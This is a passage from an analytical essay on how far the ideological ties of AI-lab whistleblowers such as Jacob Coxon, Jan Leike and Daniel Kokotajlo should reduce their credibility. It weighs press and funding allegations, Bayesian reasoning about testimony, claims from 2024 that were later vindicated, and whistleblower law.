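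Anyone whose post has just reached 100 million views will need help with press requests, so hiring a publicist on 9 September would not show who planned the events of 8 September. The Soares claim would be stronger evidence of coordination, because it implies that the firm knew beforehand, but it would not be conclusive. A firm that represents many AI safety advocates must often have one of them booked for something, and Soares had plenty to talk about after the summer's break-ins. The dates of the bookings, and what DEY. told producers when it made them, would show which explanation is right.

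Coxon said he had no outside help. If he was already working with DEY. at the time, he misled the public, and people would have reason to trust him less. If he hired the firm afterwards, the statement may have been true when he made it. Pirate Wires' post gives no date for the statement or the hiring. *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026), a follow-up for the conservative site RedState, treats the matter as proved, but the Pirate Wires post relies on unnamed sources. On that evidence, it is plausible that DEY. helped Coxon with the press, but there is no proof that the firm or its clients planned his resignation. Even if all these claims were true, they would concern how he publicised his warning, and he could still have believed it. Goertzel, who is sure there was a media strategy, accepts that Coxon believed the warning.

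### The colleagues who agreed

Some of Coxon's claims do not depend on his motives, because other people could confirm them. The Associated Press reported that two current Anthropic employees replied to him in agreement. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that he and others really did believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one.

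Hubinger only partly endorsed the posts. He confirmed that people at Anthropic hold the fear, though his timeframe extends several years past the end of the decade, the date Coxon mentioned. His description of the company as "trying its best" is more a defence of its conduct than a criticism. Stanciuc describes the two men as drawing opposite conclusions from the same reasoning, that if one company stopped alone, the least worried competitor would take the lead. Hubinger still finds that reasoning a good enough basis for continuing his work, but Coxon no longer does.

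Bass (2026), in a long post on X, calls Anthropic and the organisations around it an "ideological monoculture" whose members "just shuffle between organizations", and concludes, "That's what Jacob Coxon is." By this account, the agreement of Coxon's colleague Hubinger adds almost no support to his warning, because both men got the belief from the same place. Bass also argues that as Anthropic grows, there is more money for warnings about AI, whatever the facts. Good Ventures' Anthropic stock rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and the foundation pays for much of the safety field, including, Bass says, the funders of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This financial argument fits Coxon badly, because his warning threatened the stock that Bass thinks the network depends on.

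The charge is right that two people from one intellectual circle who both put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent do not provide independent evidence, and Anthropic has always attracted people who think this way. But Hubinger also reported on the work he leads, and he is better placed than nearly anyone to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence. A shared ideology could make him too gloomy about what will happen without a plan, but it does much less to explain why he would say that Anthropic lacks one, since that reflects badly on both the company and him. The July letter is also harder to explain by ideology, because its signatories came from all the leading American labs and not only the one that effective altruists favour. However, they chose to sign, so the letter does not show how common their view is among their colleagues.

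Critics also drew on Amodei's response, the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which supported developing ways to control the speed of frontier research. Bass complains that Amodei proposed METR as an outside evaluator, and takes this as a sign of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. It is reasonable to suspect this of a chief executive who asks for rules, but the suspicion does little to discredit an employee who had given up his shares and was criticising that executive's company.

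### The government and the backlash on X

The charge soon reached the government. A Pentagon account said that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Around the same time, President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" are "a HOAX". By calling the fears a hoax, Trump was alleging insincerity, the accusation for which Coxon's critics have produced the least evidence. The Pentagon slogan is about allegiance. Neither statement addresses what Coxon or Hubinger said about the labs.

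Johnston, who reported these posts for Model Republic, wanted to know who was driving the backlash. Using AI tools, he ran keyword searches on X, collected more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts pushing the message and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another tied AI safety to the "woke left", and a third attacked METR. All nine had already been circulating for some time, and each rose sharply immediately after Coxon resigned. Amodei's essay probably helped turn attention to METR.

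Many of the busiest accounts had a stake in the outcome. They included the White House, a16z, the White House-linked *All-In* podcast, and three groups that campaign against AI regulation: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Johnston found that people with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, also posted heavily, as did a few commentators on the left who think the fear is industry hype, including Jim Stewartson.

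Johnston's work is useful, but it can't show as much as he wants it to. He searched for keywords from arguments he already had in mind, and studied accounts because they were making those arguments. His sample can't be used to estimate what share of Coxon's critics have industry links, or to determine whether Coxon's defenders posted in a similar pattern. One of the nine "attacks" is the argument that existing liability law can do the job of new regulation, which is an ordinary policy position. People acting separately would also be expected to post much more right after a huge news story. Thayer read too much into how quickly Coxon's friends shared his post, and Johnston's graphs could lead readers to make the same mistake about Coxon's enemies.

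The e/acc account Based Beff Jezos replied that no such funded network exists. That denial is too broad, because the campaign groups on Johnston's list plainly have funders, and in November Model Republic traced payments to influencers. But those payments do not show that anyone paid for the posts about Coxon. Johnston has good evidence that organisations with an interest in weak regulation amplified the charge, but no comparable evidence that they directed the many other people who repeated it.

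## Does an ideological motive make a whistleblower's claims less credible?

Much of the argument over Coxon was about where his beliefs came from. Rejecting a claim only because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, since a belief with a bad origin can still be true. The philosopher David Hitchcock, in *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006), describes a related argument, the circumstantial ad hominem, as alleging "some self-interested motive or dogmatic bias" behind an opponent's position. Critics allege self-interest when they say that EA donors paid a whistleblower, and bias when they call the whistleblower a true believer.

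The philosopher Douglas Walton argues in *Personal attack in argumentation* (2012) that a person's conduct, character and motives are sometimes relevant to an argument, though he warns that personal attacks are dangerous. Logic textbooks usually treat such attacks as mistakes. They are most clearly relevant when a claim rests on the speaker's word. If an engineer publishes a proof that a security system has a hole in it, readers can check the proof and ignore the engineer. But if the engineer says "I was in the meeting and they laughed about it", the evidence is the engineer's own testimony, so listeners may reasonably ask about the engineer's honesty, memory and bias.

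Even a fair attack on a witness only removes some of the support that the witness's word gave to the claim. It doesn't show that the claim is false. Some attacks go too far by trying to rule the speaker out altogether. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) studies attempts to disqualify people from making a criticism because of their personal situation. "She's a doomer, so nothing she says about the labs counts" is one such attack, and no evidence she could produce would answer it. Yap's *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* argues that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to a listener who recognises that it is irrelevant.

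### Observations, judgements and forecasts

Like Coxon's posts, most resignation statements mix several kinds of claim, and the speaker's ideology matters more to the credibility of some than of others. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, until he resigned in May 2024. In his statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *OpenAI: Exodus*, Leike wrote that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", meaning the computing power it needed for experiments. This is an observation that the company's records could confirm or refute, and after that Leike's beliefs would no longer matter.

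Leike also wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is a judgement, and someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will judge a lab's safety culture by a high standard. A listener who doesn't share that fear can reject the standard and still want to know what Leike saw.

Leike was also worried that OpenAI was not on course to solve these problems in time, which is a forecast. Ideology matters most here, because there is nothing to check yet and the forecast depends heavily on the speaker's general beliefs about AI. But the speaker's word also matters less, since outsiders can examine the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, put the chance of human-level AI by 2027 at 50 per cent and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent, according to a *New York Times* report carried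 by the NZ Herald. He had once expected human-level AI around 2050 and changed his mind as he saw how fast the technology was improving, so his timeline at least was not a fixed doctrine. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists prominent researchers who thought such fears overblown, among them Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, and knowing who has ties to effective altruism would not settle that dispute.

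### How large should the discount be?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener initially sees a 30 per cent chance that a company broke a safety promise. Out of 1,000 such companies, 300 broke the promise and 700 kept it. Suppose also that a neutral insider would report a broken promise at half of the companies that broke it and at 5 per cent of those that kept it. That makes 150 true reports and 35 false ones, so a listener who hears such a report should be 81 per cent confident that the company broke its promise.

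A committed insider makes the report 80 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 40 per cent of the time if it is false, and so is more willing to speak up either way. That produces 240 true reports and 280 false ones, so the listener's confidence rises only to 46 per cent. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. It is ten for the neutral insider and only two for the committed one.

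The critics are right that ideological commitment can make a report much weaker evidence. But the report still raised the listener's confidence from 30 to 46 per cent. It would be worthless only if the insider were equally likely to make it whether or not it was true. A critic who dismisses someone as "just an EA" is in effect asserting this without showing it.

Suppose a document turns up that the insider did not help create, and that is 50 times more likely to exist if the company broke its promise than if it kept it. The listener who had heard only the committed insider goes from 46 to 98 per cent confident that the company broke its promise. The listener who had heard the neutral insider reaches 99.5 per cent. The gap between them shrinks from 35 points to less than two, so further research into the insider's friends would be a waste of time.

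By the same arithmetic, a committed insider's silence is reassuring. If that person had every chance to report a broken promise and didn't, the listener's estimate should fall from 30 per cent to about 13, compared with 18 if the neutral insider said nothing. Coxon's statement that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors is stronger evidence because he was so worried about the company.

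Defenders of whistleblowers often point to the money they gave up. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit paperwork although he expected this to cost him equity worth about $1.7 million, which Mowshowitz puts at 85 per cent of his family's net worth. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere and not motivated by money. It is not evidence against an ideological motive, because a true believer would be likely to make the same sacrifice. In the example, such a sacrifice gives no reason to lower the committed insider's 40 per cent rate of false reports.

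### What became of the 2024 claims

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. In the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, she wrote that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. Both Piper and Kokotajlo, the best-known employee who refused, had links to effective altruism. Kokotajlo had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group with roots in the movement, and Piper wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by EA ideas.

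None of that mattered once OpenAI had to answer for the documents. Altman acknowledged the provision, which confirmed that the threat Piper had reported was real. Within a week the company was releasing most former employees from their promises, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. OpenAI told them it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed. By that account Kokotajlo kept his equity, though he couldn't have known he would when he refused to sign.

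Whether Altman knew about it remains in dispute. He said that he "did not know this was happening". Gizmodo reported that he and other executives had signed documents containing the equity terms. His signature is good evidence that he had the chance to know, but busy executives do sign things they haven't read. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later declared in a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then joined Anthropic, so a sceptic could question his claim on grounds of commercial rivalry, without mentioning ideology.

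Leike's complaint about computing power also held up fairly well. In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised the Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never got close to that much. Managers also routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. One of Kahn's sources pointed out that nobody had defined how to count the 20%, so OpenAI could in theory have delivered most of it in the fourth year. However, the company disbanded the team within a year of making the promise.

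In April 2026 a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz quoted four people who had worked on or closely with the team as saying that it received between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's computing power, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it saved the better hardware for profitable work. The percentages in the two articles may not be comparable, because the promise concerned computing power secured by July 2023 and the later figure concerns the company's total. Readers also cannot check the anonymous sources for EA ties, or know whether some of them spoke to both publications. Still, OpenAI could easily have refuted the claim by publishing its own figures, and Kahn received no reply when he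 asked for comment.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the test in India

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn", an open letter asking AI companies to stop using agreements that silence critics and to let staff raise safety concerns anonymously. Some of the signatories had EA ties. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Casey Newton complained that people who sign such letters fail to connect their general worries to their own companies' products and decisions. He acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, and thought employees should be free to talk about the risks they saw.

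Newton found only one specific complaint in the accompanying *New York Times* interview, and Microsoft had denied it. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that some OpenAI staff believed contained GPT-4, then unreleased. He had heard that Microsoft did this without approval from the two companies' joint safety board, and that the board did nothing when it found out. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

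The Indian news outlet Madhyamam reports that Microsoft, after first denying it, has confirmed that it tested GPT-4 in Bing in India. The *New Yorker* found that an OpenAI employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a board meeting to ask whether she knew about "the breach" in India, which Altman had not mentioned in hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said the matter was "kind of completely ignored". A sceptic could discount Hilton, who signed the letter with Kokotajlo, and McCauley, who had been a trustee of an EA charity. Microsoft's confirmation is much harder to discount, because the company had every reason to stand by its denial. But Microsoft confirmed only the use of GPT-4, and the claim that the safety board then did nothing still depends on insiders' accounts.

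Other claims from that year were never clearly tested. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to 16, and Goldman named many of those who had left. But Kokotajlo was guessing at their reasons when he said they were "sort of individually giving up". Sources told Fortune that employees had only nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch that May. An OpenAI representative said, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that the team assessing catastrophic risks had executives' full support. Both may be true, since whether nine days was enough depends on what the testers needed to do.

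### Complaints that have nothing to do with EA

Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years because he had concluded that it was breaking copyright law. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes his argument that ChatGPT could substitute for some of the websites that supplied its training data, and had already drawn visitors away from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. OpenAI replied that such training is fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic and Meta on the training itself, but one accepted that training could be unlawful if the resulting model flooded a market with competing works. Neither case settled whether OpenAI had broken the law.

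Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in early 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. In a *New York Times* essay quoted by the radio station KFGO, she wrote that she saw "a potential for manipulating users". Her warning is a forecast, so it is harder to confirm than the fact that a company sells advertisements.

Neither complaint is a standard effective altruist concern, yet neither has been vindicated as clearly as Piper's report or Kokotajlo's claim about India. The kind of claim explains this difference better than the claimant's ideology does. Contracts and software tests leave records, while a fair use dispute can take years to litigate and a fear about advertising may take just as long to come true or fade.

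These examples show that some insiders with EA ties made accurate claims about things a company had first denied or kept quiet. They can't be used to estimate how often whistleblowers are right, with or without EA ties. Journalists pursued these cases because documents had leaked or several people were willing to talk, and they would seldom have written a second article about a claim that came to nothing.

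### What the law asks about motive

Lawmakers faced a similar problem when deciding which employees to protect from retaliation. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive bases protection on whether the person had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time. Its recitals say that the person's motives should be irrelevant to that decision.

Britain's 1998 law, by contrast, originally protected most disclosures only if workers made them "in good faith". In 2004 the Court of Appeal held that a worker who acted mainly out of personal hostility could lose protection even if she reasonably believed what she said. Parliament dropped the requirement in 2013. A tribunal can now cut a worker's compensation by up to a quarter for bad faith, but can't deny protection for that reason. To be protected, a worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the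 public interest.

California's SB 53 protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information they disclose reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, also uses a reasonable-belief standard. It would cover reports that a company failed to respond properly to a serious danger, even if the company broke no law. This wider coverage matters for AI because, as the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig pointed out when he represented the "Right to Warn" group, traditional protections mostly cover reports of illegal activity, and much of what worries these employees is legal.

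A sincere effective altruist and an employee with a grudge can both meet the test in whistleblower laws that require a reasonable belief. But these laws determine whom an employer may punish, and a regulator who receives a protected report still has to find out whether it is true.

### Are several insiders several witnesses?

The critics' best reply is Bass's argument about Coxon and Hubinger, that people who got their fear of AI from the same place are not independent witnesses. Ian Duncan, a software engineer, argues this more broadly in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026). He traces the loudest warnings to the rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking that overlaps with effective altruism. He calls them a social scene rather than "a secret society coordinating over dinner", and says friendships, romances and funding link its members across the institutions now asking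 for the public's trust.

In the example above, three committed insiders who each found separate evidence of the broken promise would together raise the listener's probability from 30 per cent to 77. If the second and third were repeating what the first believed, it would rise only to 46. Most real groups of whistleblowers probably fall in between, and a critic who points out their shared background gives a good reason to choose a lower number.

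But people who share a belief can still know different things. Leike knew what happened to his team's requests for computing power, and Kokotajlo knew what colleagues had told him about India. Their shared fear of AI might explain why both thought these matters were important, but not why both were largely right about the facts.

People from different circles also sometimes agree. The *New Yorker* reported that Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who were never close friends, each compiled documents on Altman and reached similar conclusions about his honesty. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine as saying the documents recorded "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei has long had friends and relatives in effective altruism, while Sutskever is not known for any connection to it. Both men later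 founded rival companies, but Sutskever was still at OpenAI and had a great deal to lose when he sent his memos to the board.

Employees who stay are not independent witnesses either. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on majority opinion and people's incentives, so it is no surprise when staff conclude that their company should win the race. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, the great majority of employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Newton noted that the company's commercial prospects had made their equity worth millions of dollars. Anyone who counts the letter's thirteen signatories as fewer than thirteen independent witnesses because they share beliefs should also discount those hundreds of employees because they share a financial interest.
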